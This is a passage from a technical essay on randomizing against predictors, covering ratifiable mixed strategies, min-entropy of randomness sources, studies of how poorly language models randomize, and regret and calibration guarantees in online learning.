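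Halpern also gives an example in which mixing isn't penalized but the evidence doesn't mix. A predictor puts $1,000 in a red or a blue box, whichever it expects you not to take. You choose by setting a dial to the probability *α* of taking the red box. If the evidence did mix, the money would be in the red box with probability 1 − *α*, and the only ratifiable setting would be ½.

Now suppose that whenever the predictor foresees a setting strictly between 0 and 1, it puts the money in the red box. Then no setting is ratifiable. If you have settled on a mixture, you would rather take the red box for certain. If you have settled on either box for certain, the money is in the other one.

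Yet people who randomize can do well against this predictor. A setting of 99.9% wins $999 on average, almost twice what a fair coin won before. There is no best setting, because you can always gain by moving closer to 100% without reaching it. Weirich's rule doesn't help either, since it assumes a finite list of options.

### Diagonalizing against the odds

The diagonal argument failed against the man's coin because Death had to name a city, and running the man's procedure gave only odds. The post *two types of updatelessness* raises the question of whether a decision problem could exploit the way an agent picks its mixed strategy. It can, if the predictor aims at the odds themselves:

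1. Take any deterministic procedure that outputs a probability of going to Aleppo. A pure choice is a probability of 0 or 1.
2. Let the predictor run it in advance. Suppose the output is 50%.
3. Let the predictor pay 0 to a man who uses exactly those odds and 10 to a man who uses any others.
4. The man runs his procedure, tosses a fair coin, and gets 0 wherever it sends him.
5. At 51%, he would have got 10.

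This predictor doesn't need to know how the coin will land. Reading the odds is enough.

The man could try to choose his odds at random. For example, he could toss a fair coin to decide between one coin that sends him to Aleppo 20% of the time and another that sends him there 80% of the time. If the predictor pays according to which of these coins he ends up using, it has to guess, and he gets 10 at least half the time. But if it pays according to his overall chance of going to Aleppo, the extra toss achieves nothing. That chance is

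½ × 20% + ½ × 80% = 50%,

and the predictor can calculate this too. However many coins he uses to choose among other coins, the result is a single probability.

Every procedure gets 0 against this predictor, so the problem can't show that one decision theory is better than another. The problem also violates the condition that randomizing carries no penalty. Two men who both arrive in Aleppo, one after flipping a 50% coin and the other after flipping a 51% coin, get different payoffs because their coins had different odds.

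With a less extreme predictor, the man's outcome depends only on the forecast and the city he actually reaches. Such a predictor can still prevent any odds from being stable. Suppose Death waits in whichever city the man is more likely to choose, and in Damascus if the two are equally likely. A fair coin then saves the man half the time, but even those odds are unstable, because Death will be in Damascus and Aleppo is certainly safe.

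### How continuity restores stable odds

Death's rule defeats every choice of odds because it jumps at 50%. Suppose instead that as the man's chance of going to Aleppo rises from 49% to 51%, Death's chance of waiting there rises steadily from 0 to 1. If the man tosses a fair coin, Death is then equally likely to be in either city, so tossing the coin is ratifiable.

For the general argument with two actions, let *g*(*p*) be how much more going to Aleppo is worth than going to Damascus to a man who has decided to go to Aleppo with probability *p*.

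- If *g*(1) is zero or more, going to Aleppo for certain is ratifiable.
- If *g*(0) is zero or less, staying for certain is ratifiable.
- Otherwise *g* starts above zero and ends below it. If it changes continuously, it must equal zero somewhere in between, and those odds are ratifiable.

For the two unequal cities, *g*(*p*) = 10 − 15*p*, which gives the familiar 2/3.

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) extend this to any finite number of actions. They prove that ratifiable odds exist whenever the payoff of each action varies continuously with the agent's odds. Like Halpern, they rely on Shizuo Kakutani's 1941 fixed-point theorem. Computer scientists also use the theorem to construct randomized oracles, which let machines predict one another.

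With three actions, we can picture all the possible odds as the points of a triangle whose corners are the pure choices. For each point *x*, let *f*(*x*) be the set of odds that look best to someone who has settled on *x*. The odds *x* are ratifiable if *x* is itself in *f*(*x*). Kakutani's theorem says that such a point exists if the set of possible odds is closed, bounded and convex, as a triangle is, and if *f* has three properties:

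- *f*(*x*) is never empty. Some odds always look best, because a continuous payoff on a closed and bounded set has a maximum.
- *f*(*x*) has no gaps. If two mixtures both look best, so does every mixture of them. This holds if mixing costs nothing.
- *f* has no jumps of a certain kind. If *y*₁, *y*₂, … look best from *x*₁, *x*₂, …, and the two sequences approach *y* and *x*, then *y* must look best from *x*. This holds if payoffs are continuous.

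A fee for randomizing creates a gap, because staying and going look equally good when Death is equally likely to be in either city, but every mixture of them is worse by the fee. An abrupt change in Death's rule at 50% creates a jump, because staying looks best at odds just above 50% but not at exactly 50%.

A continuous payoff doesn't guarantee odds the man would stick with if the predictor can pay him based on the odds themselves. It could pay him 10 times the difference between his odds and its forecast. This payoff is continuous, but any odds he settled on would match the forecast and earn 0, and he could earn more by switching to different odds.

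On the other hand, a jump doesn't always remove every stable choice. Nozick's clause creates one, but two-boxing is ratifiable anyway.

### Stable odds may pay badly

Kakutani's theorem guarantees that stable odds exist, but it doesn't establish how many there are, how to find them or how good their payoffs are. Suppose you and a copy of yourself each pick A or B independently, using the same odds. You get 2 if you both pick A, 1 if you both pick B, and 0 if you differ. As Bell and colleagues point out, always picking A, always picking B, and picking A a third of the time are all ratifiable. Their expected payoffs are 2, 1 and about 0.67.

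Another of their examples is much worse for ratifiability. If an agent takes the first of two actions with probability *p*, the actions pay

- first action: 1 − 100(*p* − ½)²
- second action: −100(*p* − ½)².

Here the penalty is for being predictable, and it is smallest when both actions are equally likely. The best policy to choose in advance is to take the first action 50.5% of the time, which yields 0.5025 on average. But the first action always yields 1 more than the second, so the only ratifiable policy is to take it every time, which yields −24. Because the payoffs are continuous, Kakutani's theorem guarantees that a ratifiable policy exists, but in this case that policy is almost the worst available.

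### Can a predictor respond to exact odds?

Bell and colleagues think that many realistic problems are continuous. Even with an agent's source code, a predictor may be unable to work out the exact probabilities of the agent's actions, but it can always estimate them by running the agent repeatedly. A small change in these probabilities only slightly changes the chance of any given set of results. With a fixed number of runs, the expected payoff of each action is a polynomial in the probabilities, and therefore continuous.

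Suppose the predictor in Halpern's red and blue boxes example simulates you *n* times, with a fresh coin each time. If every simulation takes the red box, the predictor concludes that you always do and puts the $1,000 in the blue box. Otherwise it puts the money in the red box. If you take the red box with probability *α*, the blue box holds the money with probability *α*^*n*, and the ratifiable odds are those for which *α*^*n* = ½.

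| Simulations | Ratifiable chance of red | Average winnings | Best chance of red | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $500 | 50% | $500 |
| 10 | 93.3% | $500 | 79.9% | $736 |
| 100 | 99.3% | $500 | 95.5% | $946 |
| 1,000 | 99.93% | $500 | 99.3% | $992 |

So sampling restores a stable choice, but you never win more than $500 on average by making it. With the best odds, you win more on average as the number of simulations grows, because the predictor becomes more likely to notice that you randomize, and you want it to notice.

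The stable odds also become harder to achieve. With 100 simulations, a player who takes the red box 99% of the time has a 63% chance of finding the money there. At 99.5%, the chance is only 39%, so a change of half a percentage point reverses which box is better.

Sampling guarantees continuity only if the payoffs are finite. A predictor could run two simulations and impose an infinite punishment whenever their choices differed. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of taking the other action would then make the expected payoff infinitely bad, while a pure choice would be safe. With a finite punishment, the expected loss approaches zero as the chance of taking the other action does.

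Some agents also make sampling unnecessary. If the man sets his odds on a dial that Death can read, or his program contains an instruction to go to Aleppo with probability 0.5, Death can know the odds exactly, and its response can change abruptly at a particular value. A predictor limited to sampling could never be sure that an agent doesn't randomize, because any finite run of identical choices might have come from a heavily biased coin.

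## Find a source of bits the predictor cannot foresee

So far we have assumed that Death can't foresee the man's coin. A real agent has to get random bits from somewhere, such as a program, a physical device or its own head, and no source is random to everybody. Neal's example of a mental coin is the sum of your phone number's digits, which is unpredictable only to someone who hasn't worked it out. The man needs bits that Death can't guess, even if others can.

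### Measure the predictor's best guess

Suppose Death uses everything it knows to guess how the coin will land, and is right with probability *g*. The coin's min-entropy, measured in bits, is

−log₂ *g*.

A fair coin holds 1 bit if Death knows nothing about it (*g* = ½) and none if Death can foresee it (*g* = 1). In the original problem, survival is worth 10 in either city, so the man's expected payoff is 10(1 − *g*). If Death guesses right with probability 0.6, the coin holds 0.74 bits and the man expects 4 instead of 5.

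More destinations help. If the man can flee to any of ten equally good cities and picks one at random with equal probability, Death's best guess is right one time in ten, so the man survives 90% of the time. The choice has 3.32 bits of entropy.

The more familiar measure, Shannon entropy, averages over all the outcomes, so it can be high even when one guess is likely to be right. A 60–40 coin has 0.97 bits of Shannon entropy, almost as much as a fair coin. For a worse case, suppose the man stays in Damascus half the time and otherwise picks evenly among 1,024 other cities. His choice has 6 bits of Shannon entropy, but Death catches him half the time by waiting in Damascus. He would be much safer with the ten cities.

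The man can also make his choice harder to predict by combining several tosses of a biased coin. If he tosses the 60–40 coin twice and goes to Aleppo when the results differ, Death predicts his destination correctly only if its guesses about the two tosses are both right or both wrong, which has probability 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. If he tosses it three times and goes to Aleppo on an odd number of heads, the probability falls to 0.504 and he expects 4.96.

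This works only if the tosses are independent from Death's point of view. Suppose the first toss is fair, but the second has a 60% chance of matching it. Death can't guess either toss by itself with more than 60% accuracy, but it can guess whether they match 60% of the time, so combining them gains the man nothing. A cleverer way of combining tosses won't solve the general problem because, according to *Quantum Random Number Generators* (2026), classical methods of purifying randomness need at least two independent weak sources.

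### What each source assumes about the predictor

| Source of bits | What the predictor must lack |
|---|---|
| Pseudorandom generator | The seed, and enough computing power to find it |
| Physical noise | A way to predict, observe or tamper with the device |
| Test on entangled photons | Foreknowledge of how the stations will measure the photons |
| Remote quantum computer | Enough computing power to fake its answers in time |
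| Improvisation | A good model of the person improvising |

A pseudorandom generator is a program that expands a short starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. To someone who knows the program, a million bits generated from a 32-bit seed have at most 32 bits of min-entropy, and to someone who also knows the seed, they have none.

Statistical tests can't rule out a predictor that foresees your bits. Pavlovic and colleagues give the example of the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on written one after another in binary. In the long run, all patterns of a given length appear equally often, yet anyone who spots the rule can predict every bit. They therefore define randomness relative to the programs an opponent can run, so a sequence that is random to a weak opponent may be predictable to a stronger one.

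Hardware generators measure a physical process. Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues (2024) point out in *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* that the user has to trust a model of how the components behave. A flaw could leak information to an adversary or let the adversary control the output.

Their own source does not rely on such a model. A laser produces pairs of entangled photons, which travel to two stations about 110 metres apart. While the photons are in flight, each station randomly picks one of two ways to measure its photon. The results show correlations that would be impossible if the photons had carried fixed answers to every measurement and no signal could pass between the stations in time. The strength of these correlations limits how well anyone could have predicted the results, however the devices work inside. Each run makes 15 million trials in about a minute.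 If the results contain at least 820 bits of min-entropy, a computer converts them into 512 almost perfectly uniform bits. In the first 40 days, 7,434 of 7,454 runs succeeded.

Kavuri and colleagues have to assume that nothing signals faster than light, that the recording equipment is secure, and that the stations choose their measurements independently of the devices. The last assumption may fail against Death, which could prepare answers that pass the test if it had built the photon source and could foresee the measurements.

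The method also seems circular, because choosing the measurements already requires randomness. Physicists have partly avoided this problem by starting from imperfectly random bits, as the experiment in *Device-Independent Randomness Amplification* (2024) did. Roger Colbeck and Renato Renner published the first such protocol in 2012. It tolerated bits that an adversary could guess up to 55.8% of the time, so the man's 60–40 coin would be too predictable for it.

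Death makes up its appointment book weeks in advance, so the man can safely use bits generated after that, even public ones like those Kavuri and colleagues publish. If he used a coin toss from last year, he would also have to keep the result secret from Death.

Using the remote quantum computer requires assuming a limit on the predictor's computing power. In *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor*, Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues (2025) sent random sequences of quantum operations over the internet to a 56-qubit machine, which returned a 56-bit sample for each in 2.15 seconds on average. Simulating one sequence would have taken about 100 seconds on Frontier, then the most powerful supercomputer. The team used supercomputers to check some of the samples. If the samples came back quickly and those checked scored well, many must have come from a quantum computer, whose samples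 are random.

The team certified 71,313 bits of entropy from 30,010 samples (about 1.68 million bits), against an adversary with limited computing power who mixes honest quantum samples with simulated ones. *Certified randomness amplification by dynamically probing remote random quantum states* (2025) extends the method to imperfect starting bits and requires the limit on computing power to hold only during the experiment. I doubt either result would reassure the man in Damascus, because a Death that can simulate his mind in detail may well have a better computer than Frontier.

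### When the simulated copy tosses the same coin

A predictor that simulates the agent doesn't need to foresee the coin if its copy of the agent can draw the same bits. Suppose the man and his copy each toss a fair coin, the coins land the same way with probability *a*, and Death waits wherever the copy goes. The man's expected payoff is 10(1 − *a*), which is 5 if the coins are independent, 4 if they agree 60% of the time, and 0 if they always agree. He can't find out *a* by testing his own coin, because it is fair whatever *a* is.

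He needs his action and the copy's to be independent given the odds they share. Someone who already knew those odds would then learn nothing more about where he is going by watching the copy.

An appendix to *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* shows how much this matters. It modifies the adversarial offer, in which a seller offers two boxes at $1 each. In the modified version, the seller simulates a copy of the buyer once and puts $3 in the box that the copy doesn't take. If the copy takes neither, she puts the money in a random box.

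If the buyer and the copy can randomize independently, the buyer's best policy is still to pick a box by tossing a fair coin, for an average gain of 50 cents. If they share the same bits, the copy always takes the same box as the buyer, so every box he buys is empty and his best policy is to decline.

A follower of CDT will still buy a box, even if he thinks he may be the simulation. Suppose he expects both himself and the copy to decline. If he is the real buyer, each box has an even chance of holding $3 and is worth 50 cents more than its price. If he is the simulation, his choice makes no difference, because he expects the real buyer to take nothing. So any chance of being real is enough to make him buy. The thought that one may be a simulation made CDT agree with the best advance policy in Newcomb's problem, but it doesn't here, because the two agents can't randomize separately.

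### A language model's odds and its seed

Language models clearly show the difference between knowing the probability of each outcome and knowing which outcome will be drawn. At each step, a model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The software then draws one using a random number generator. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) write the output as a function of the prompt, the generator's seed, and the temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more or less even.

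A predictor that has the model, the prompt and the temperature can work out the odds of each possible next token. If it also has the seed, it can work out the token itself. Two copies of a model can therefore randomize independently if they have separate seeds, but will give the same answer if they share a seed and run in exactly the same way.

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, built a predictor to play against versions of Llama 3.1. The predictor read each model's probabilities for its next move and played the best reply to the most likely move. They compared the base model, which has only learned to continue text, with versions trained further to follow instructions.

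One of their games was hide and seek, which is Death in Damascus with seven cities. A player who chose each city with equal probability would escape 85.7% of the time. The larger base model escaped 75.5% of the time, and Meta's own instruction-following version only 31%. At rock-paper-scissors, over 500 games of ten rounds, the same two models lost 49% and 67% of rounds. The predictor never saw a seed, and it hardly needed one because the models favored some choices so heavily.

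### How well people and models randomize unaided

People aren't good at this either, as Aaronson's program for guessing keystrokes showed. West and Potts note that people asked for random numbers favour 7 and avoid repeats. These habits differ from person to person, and *FLIPS* (2026) cites research that identified people by their departures from randomness alone.

A group can look random even if its members don't. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) summarizes decades of laboratory games in which the overall frequencies often came close to the equilibrium odds while individual players departed from them. Professional tennis players and penalty takers come closer to those odds. Some people like having a coin even when nobody is trying to predict them. In one experiment Foster cites, 29% of subjects choosing between two lotteries were willing at least once to pay a little for a simulated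 coin toss to decide.

Models asked for a single random choice do worse than people. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), Jang, Kim and Lee sent GPT-4o, a 2024 model, 200 separate requests of each kind. The table shows some of their results, along with Aaronson's and those from hide and seek, converted to min-entropy.

| Choice | Best guess is right | Min-entropy | If perfectly even |
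|---|---|---|---|
| People pressing one of two keys | 70–80% | 0.32–0.51 bits | 1 bit |
| GPT-4o, coin flip | 85% (heads) | 0.23 bits | 1 bit |
| GPT-4o, number from 1 to 10 | 97% (7) | 0.04 bits | 3.32 bits |
| GPT-4o, number from 1 to 100 | 78% (42) | 0.36 bits | 6.64 bits |
| Llama 3.1 base, seven hiding places | 24.5% | 2.03 bits | 2.81 bits |
| Llama 3.1 instruct, seven hiding places | 69% | 0.54 bits | 2.81 bits |

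A man who let GPT-4o pick among his ten cities would survive about 3% of the time instead of 90%.

Jang and colleagues found that the model could describe the distribution they requested but did not sample from it. When they asked it to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it chose A in all 200 requests, though it gave the correct percentages when asked to describe the distribution. Raising the temperature would hardly help. On some tasks the model gave one answer such a high probability that a 70–30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, and the maximum setting is 2.

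Instruction training seems to make the problem worse. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) reports that in all 15 usable pairs of models, the models chose numbers less evenly after it. Newer models have the same problem. In coin-toss tests for *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always answered tails in English, Chinese and Spanish, but leaned towards heads in French.

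Letting a model see its earlier choices evens out the frequencies without making the choices unpredictable. When West and Potts asked for ten random numbers from 0 to 10, the instruction-trained models most often produced no repeats. A random list would have no repeats only about once in 650 times. After nine different numbers, a predictor can use this habit to narrow the tenth to two candidates.

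### Choosing the odds and carrying them out

An agent might fail to randomize because it picks the wrong odds or because it can't carry out the right ones. Foster tested these two causes separately in six models: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning.

Foster tested the second by telling the models to choose one letter with a stated probability, between 1% and 99%, and the other letter otherwise. When the probabilities were unequal and the models reasoned before answering, four of the six chose the more likely letter every time. Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies, and Nemotron in 46 of 3,840.

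In another version, the models made ten choices in a row and could see their previous ones. When told to mix equally, five of the six came close to an even split, but only by switching letters 80% to 99% of the time. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, compared with about 12 expected if the choices were independent. A predictor that always guessed a switch would have easily beaten these models.

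The test of choosing odds was a lopsided game of matching pennies. Matching on "Top" paid the matcher two, four or eight times the base prize, and matching on "Bottom" always paid twice the base prize. In equilibrium the matcher still plays Top half the time, because the matcher's odds must leave the other player indifferent, and that player's prizes haven't changed. Yet with the largest prize, the models played Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies. In a 2001 experiment by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, 96% of people also chose Top with that prize. An opponent who foresees this plays the other side, and the matcher gets only the base prize.

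Many of the models failed to randomize even though their own reasoning called for it. Foster read a sample of that reasoning, and all 16 Gemma replies worked out the equilibrium odds and then argued for a single action. In one, Gemma wrote that it should be flipping a coin, continued, "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top. *Failure to Mix* (2025) describes the same gap between working out a mixed strategy and playing it.

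Foster then offered the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. The tool nearly solved the problem of carrying out stated odds. Haiku's average error fell from 16.8 percentage points to 2.1, about what chance would produce in a sample of that size. In the game, however, the models chose whether to use the tool. Haiku used it almost always, and Foster could find no clear way for an opponent to profit from Haiku or Luna. Gemma used it in only 7% of decisions at the two larger prizes. Against Gemma and the other three models, a well-informed opponent could still earn about 4% to 14% more than in equilibrium.

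A model without such a tool can improvise one. Misaki and Akiba told models to write out a random string first and then calculate their choice from it. A common method was to add up the characters' numerical codes and take the remainder after division. For a two-way choice, this works the same way as checking whether the man's tosses give an odd number of heads. With this instruction, DeepSeek-R1 reproduced a 30–70 coin about as accurately as a pseudorandom generator. It also roughly broke even at rock-paper-scissors against ten programs designed to exploit patterns, although the programs had access to all the previous moves and the model didn't.

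Those programs had access only to the model's moves. Misaki and Akiba also had a model write strings at temperature zero, which removes the random draw, and found that the strings became more complex the longer it reasoned. Such a string might work as well as coin flips against an opponent who sees only the moves. But a predictor with a copy of the model and the prompt could generate the same string, so it could foresee every bit.

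## What randomizing guarantees over many rounds

The man in Damascus chooses once. If the stakes were lower and he had random bits that Death couldn't foresee, he could face the same problem thousands of times and adjust his odds as he went. Learning theorists study this as a game in which a forecaster guesses "yes" or "no" each round and an adversary sets the outcome. The forecaster is our agent, and the adversary is the predictor, whose job is to foresee the guess and make it wrong.

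Suppose a deterministic forecaster plays 10,000 rounds against the adversary. Before each round, the adversary can run the forecaster's procedure, as Death did, and choose the opposite outcome, so the forecaster errs all 10,000 times. But one of the two answers must have been correct in at least half the rounds, so always giving that answer would have produced at most 5,000 errors. The forecaster's regret, which is its number of errors minus those of the better constant guess on the same outcomes, is therefore at least 5,000. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006) gives the general result that an adversary can always make a deterministic forecaster's regret at least half the number of rounds.

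A forecaster who tosses a fair coin in each of 10,000 rounds expects 5,000 errors, whatever the adversary does. No one can guarantee fewer expected errors, but the coin can't take advantage of lopsided outcomes. If the outcome is "yes" in 9,000 rounds, the coin-tosser still expects 5,000 errors, while always guessing "yes" produces only 1,000. The forecaster would like to do nearly as well as the better of the two constant guesses, "always yes" and "always no", on every possible sequence of outcomes.

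A simple strategy is to guess "yes" with probability equal to the fraction of past rounds that were "yes", but this can do worse than always guessing "yes". Lecture slides by Sridharan give an example in which the outcome is "no" for the first third of the rounds and "yes" for the rest. Over 10,000 rounds, the strategy makes about 3,662 errors on average, compared with 3,333 for always guessing "yes". The difference of 329 grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so it stays at about 3.3% of rounds however many are played.

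### Exponential weights

A better method favours the more successful answer more strongly as its lead grows. The exponential-weights algorithm does this for any number of actions *N*, as long as each action's loss in a round is between 0 and 1. In the guessing game, the loss is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a correct one.

1. Give every action a weight of 1.
2. In each round, choose an action at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
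3. When the outcome is known, work out what every action would have lost, including those not chosen.
4. Multiply the weight of an action that would have lost ℓ by e^(−ηℓ), and go back to step 2.

The number η sets how fast the algorithm reacts. For *T* rounds, a good choice is √(8 ln *N* / *T*), which is 0.0235 for two actions and 10,000 rounds. With this η, if "yes" has been right one more time than "no", the algorithm guesses "yes" with probability 50.6%. If "yes" has been right 100 more times, the probability is 91%.

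The expected regret is then at most √(*T* ln *N* / 2). The proof follows the total of the weights, *W*:

- *W* starts at *N*. If the best action loses *L* altogether, its final weight is e^(−η*L*), so *W* ends at e^(−η*L*) or more.
- In each round, *W* is multiplied by the average of e^(−ηℓ), weighted by the algorithm's odds. By a standard inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding, this average is at most e^(−η*m* + η²/8), where *m* is the algorithm's expected loss in that round.
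- If the expected losses add up to *M*, *W* therefore ends at *N*e^(−η*M* + η²*T*/8) or less.
- Comparing the two limits on *W* and taking logarithms gives *M* − *L* ≤ (ln *N*)/η + η*T*/8. The chosen η makes the two terms on the right equal, and they add up to √(*T* ln *N* / 2).

For two actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 58.9. The forecaster's expected number of errors is therefore at most about 5,059, even against an adversary who is trying to cause them, and at most about 1,059 if the outcome is "yes" in 9,000 rounds. The bound grows slowly with the number of actions, *N*, because it depends only on the logarithm of *N*. With 1,000 actions, it is 186.

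These are averages over the forecaster's coin tosses, and bad luck can add more than the average regret. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that with 99% probability the actual regret is at most 211, which is 59 for the average regret plus 152 for luck. Both terms grow with the square root of *T*, so the bound on regret per round shrinks towards zero.

Another algorithm can improve on 59, but none can guarantee a regret below about 40. If the adversary tosses a fair coin for each outcome, every forecaster makes 5,000 errors on average. The better constant guess, picked afterwards, averages only about 4,960, because one answer usually comes up slightly more often. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that a regret of about 40 is attainable. For each possible record, set a target number of expected errors. A forecaster can hit every target exactly if the targets average *T*/2 over all records and changing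 one outcome never changes the target by more than 1. Setting the target to the errors of the better constant guess, plus 40, meets both conditions to within a fraction of an error. To find the odds for the next round, the forecaster treats all later outcomes as fair coin tosses and compares the average target after a "yes" with the average target after a "no".

### What the adversary may know

The proof for exponential weights doesn't depend on how the adversary chooses the outcomes, provided each one is settled before the coin lands. The results for two actions and 10,000 rounds are:

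| What the adversary knows when it sets an outcome | Expected regret |
|---|---|
| The algorithm, but none of its guesses (an oblivious adversary) | At most 59 |
| All past guesses (an adaptive adversary) | At most 59 |
| The current odds as well | At most 59 |
| How the current coin will land | 5,000 or more |

An adversary who knows the algorithm and the past outcomes can calculate the current odds, so the third row gives it no new information. If it always chooses the outcome the forecaster considers less likely, the outcomes alternate and the forecaster's odds move between 50–50 and 50.6–49.4. The forecaster then makes about 5,029 errors on average. In the last row, the adversary is a predictor that reads the coin, so the forecaster errs every time.

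The forecaster must draw a new random number in every round. Suppose it instead draws a single random number between 0 and 1 at the start, and guesses "yes" in any round where the algorithm's probability of "yes" is above that number. Against an oblivious adversary, the chance of an error in each round is the same as before. But an adaptive adversary can work out the number from the guesses. The first guess shows whether the number is above or below one half. The adversary then repeats the outcome that makes the current guess wrong, which moves the algorithm's probability of "yes" until the guess flips. The adversary now knows the number closely enough to predict every later guess, so the forecaster is right at most twice in 10,000 rounds.

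### When randomizing gives no advantage

*On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms* (Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues, 1994) studies a broader class of problems, in which an algorithm has to answer each request without knowing the next one. It measures the algorithm by its competitive ratio, which is the algorithm's cost divided by the cost of the best sequence of answers in hindsight.

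The classic example is paging. A computer keeps 100 pages of data in fast memory. Whenever a program requests a page that isn't there, a fault occurs, and the computer has to remove another page to make room. If there are 101 pages in all, an adversary can always request the missing one. A deterministic algorithm then faults on every request, while the best choices in hindsight cause only one fault in every 100 requests, so the ratio of faults is 100. An algorithm that removes pages at random can lower the ratio to about 5.2 against an oblivious adversary, who has to write the list of requests without knowing which page will be missing.

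An adaptive adversary sees which page the algorithm has removed and requests it next. Ben-David and colleagues distinguish two such adversaries. One has to answer its own requests as it makes them, and the algorithm's cost is compared with the cost of those answers. The stronger one can wait until the end and answer all of them optimally. They prove that randomizing gives no advantage against the stronger one, because whenever a randomized algorithm guarantees some ratio against it, some deterministic algorithm guarantees the same ratio.

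The argument treats the problem as a game between the adversary and the algorithm:

1. Suppose the adversary had a strategy that pushed every deterministic algorithm above the ratio.
2. A randomized algorithm is a random choice among deterministic ones. The same strategy would therefore push it above the ratio on average, contrary to what we assumed.
3. So the adversary has no such strategy. If the number of possible answers is finite, the algorithm must then have an answer to every request that still leaves the adversary without a winning strategy.
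4. Always giving such an answer is a deterministic algorithm with the required ratio.

This is compatible with the success of exponential weights. In Ben-David and colleagues' games, the adversary sees each answer before making its next request, and that request may determine the answer's loss. The guessing game fits this pattern only if the adversary sees the guess before setting the outcome. In that case, the adversary sees how the coin landed, and we already know that randomizing fails.

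The theorem also guarantees only that a deterministic algorithm exists, not that a computer program can carry it out. Ben-David and colleagues cite a game, due to Deng and Mahajan, in which a program that flips coins can match the best cost in hindsight, but no deterministic program can guarantee any competitive ratio. So randomizing can still help an agent that can't compute the deterministic algorithm.

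### Adversaries that react to past choices

Regret compares the forecaster's loss with that of a constant guess on the same record. That makes sense if the adversary is oblivious. If it reacts to the forecaster's choices, a constant guess would have produced a different record. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, therefore propose policy regret, which compares the forecaster's loss with what a constant guess would have lost once the adversary had reacted to it.

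No algorithm can keep policy regret low against every adaptive adversary. Suppose the player's first action is "yes" with probability *p* > 0. The adversary assigns no loss in the first round. If the first action was "yes", it assigns a loss of 1 in every later round, whatever the player does. Otherwise it never assigns any loss. Over *T* rounds, the player's expected loss is *p*(*T* − 1), while someone who always chose "no" would have lost nothing. With a fair coin and 10,000 rounds, the policy regret is about 5,000. The ordinary regret is zero, because it takes the losses in each round as given, and those were the same for both actions.

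Newcomb's problem shows how far apart the two measures can be. Suppose the game is repeated, and the predictor fills the opaque box whenever the player took one box in the previous round. Leaving aside the first round, the results per round are:

| Player | Winnings | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Always takes both | $1,000 | $0 | $999,000 |

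The player who always takes both boxes has no ordinary regret, because the predictor left the other box empty every round and taking only that box would have earned nothing. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether low policy regret guarantees low ordinary regret. It doesn't in this game, because the player who always takes one box has low policy regret but would have earned $1,000 more per round by taking both boxes with their contents unchanged.

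Arora and colleagues have a remedy for any adversary with a limited memory, such as the predictor in this example, which remembers only one round. The player divides the game into batches, repeats one action throughout each batch, and gives the learning algorithm only the average loss. If the adversary remembers *m* rounds, only the losses in the first *m* rounds of a batch depend on choices made before it. After that, the player sees the action's loss once the adversary has adjusted to it.

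The guarantee tightens slowly. With two actions, a memory of one round, and a player who sees only the loss of the action it took, Arora and colleagues' bound limits policy regret over 10,000 rounds to about 1,890, or 19% of the rounds, using batches of 16. Over a million rounds, using batches of 74, the limit falls to 4% of the rounds.

Low policy regret doesn't always mean that a player did well, either. Suppose an adversary reads the forecaster's odds and chooses the less likely outcome. Always guessing "yes" against this adversary would produce 10,000 errors. The exponential-weights forecaster makes about 5,029, so its policy regret is roughly minus 5,000. The constant guess that made only 5,000 errors on the recorded outcomes could never have done so well if actually played. A player who repeated each guess in batches of 16 would lose the benefit of randomizing, because the adversary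 would soon foresee the guess, but that player would still have no policy regret.

Constant actions are a poor benchmark when the predictor punishes all of them. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) uses a better one. Its adversary responds to the player's recent policies, which may be random, and the player is compared with the best fixed policy, judged by how well it does once the adversary has responded to it. In a simple repeated game, that policy is what we have called the best advance policy.

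### Calibrated forecasts

The same conflict between a fixed procedure and an adversary arises when a forecaster announces probabilities. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain, and similarly for every other forecast. To measure her error, we group the days by forecast, find the difference in each group between the number of rainy days and the number implied by the forecast, and add up these differences.

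In 1985 Philip Dawid and David Oakes showed that no deterministic forecaster can be calibrated on every sequence. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (Foster and Hart, 2018) describes an adversary who controls the weather and makes it rain if and only if the forecast is below 50%. Each forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points, or 0.5, so the total error over 10,000 days is at least 5,000. As in the guessing game, the adversary can predict a deterministic forecast without hearing it.

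Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra found in 1998 that a forecaster who randomizes can be calibrated if the adversary has to choose the weather without knowing the current forecast. An argument by Sergiu Hart, which Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, outline, shows why:

1. Suppose for the moment that the forecaster knows the adversary's probability of rain each day. She rounds it to the nearest multiple of 4% and announces the result.
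2. Rounding changes each forecast by at most 2 percentage points, which adds at most 200 to her error over 10,000 days.
3. The weather also departs from the adversary's probabilities by chance. She uses only 26 different forecasts, so these departures add at most about 255 on average.
4. So for every strategy the adversary might use, she has a reply with an expected error of at most 455.
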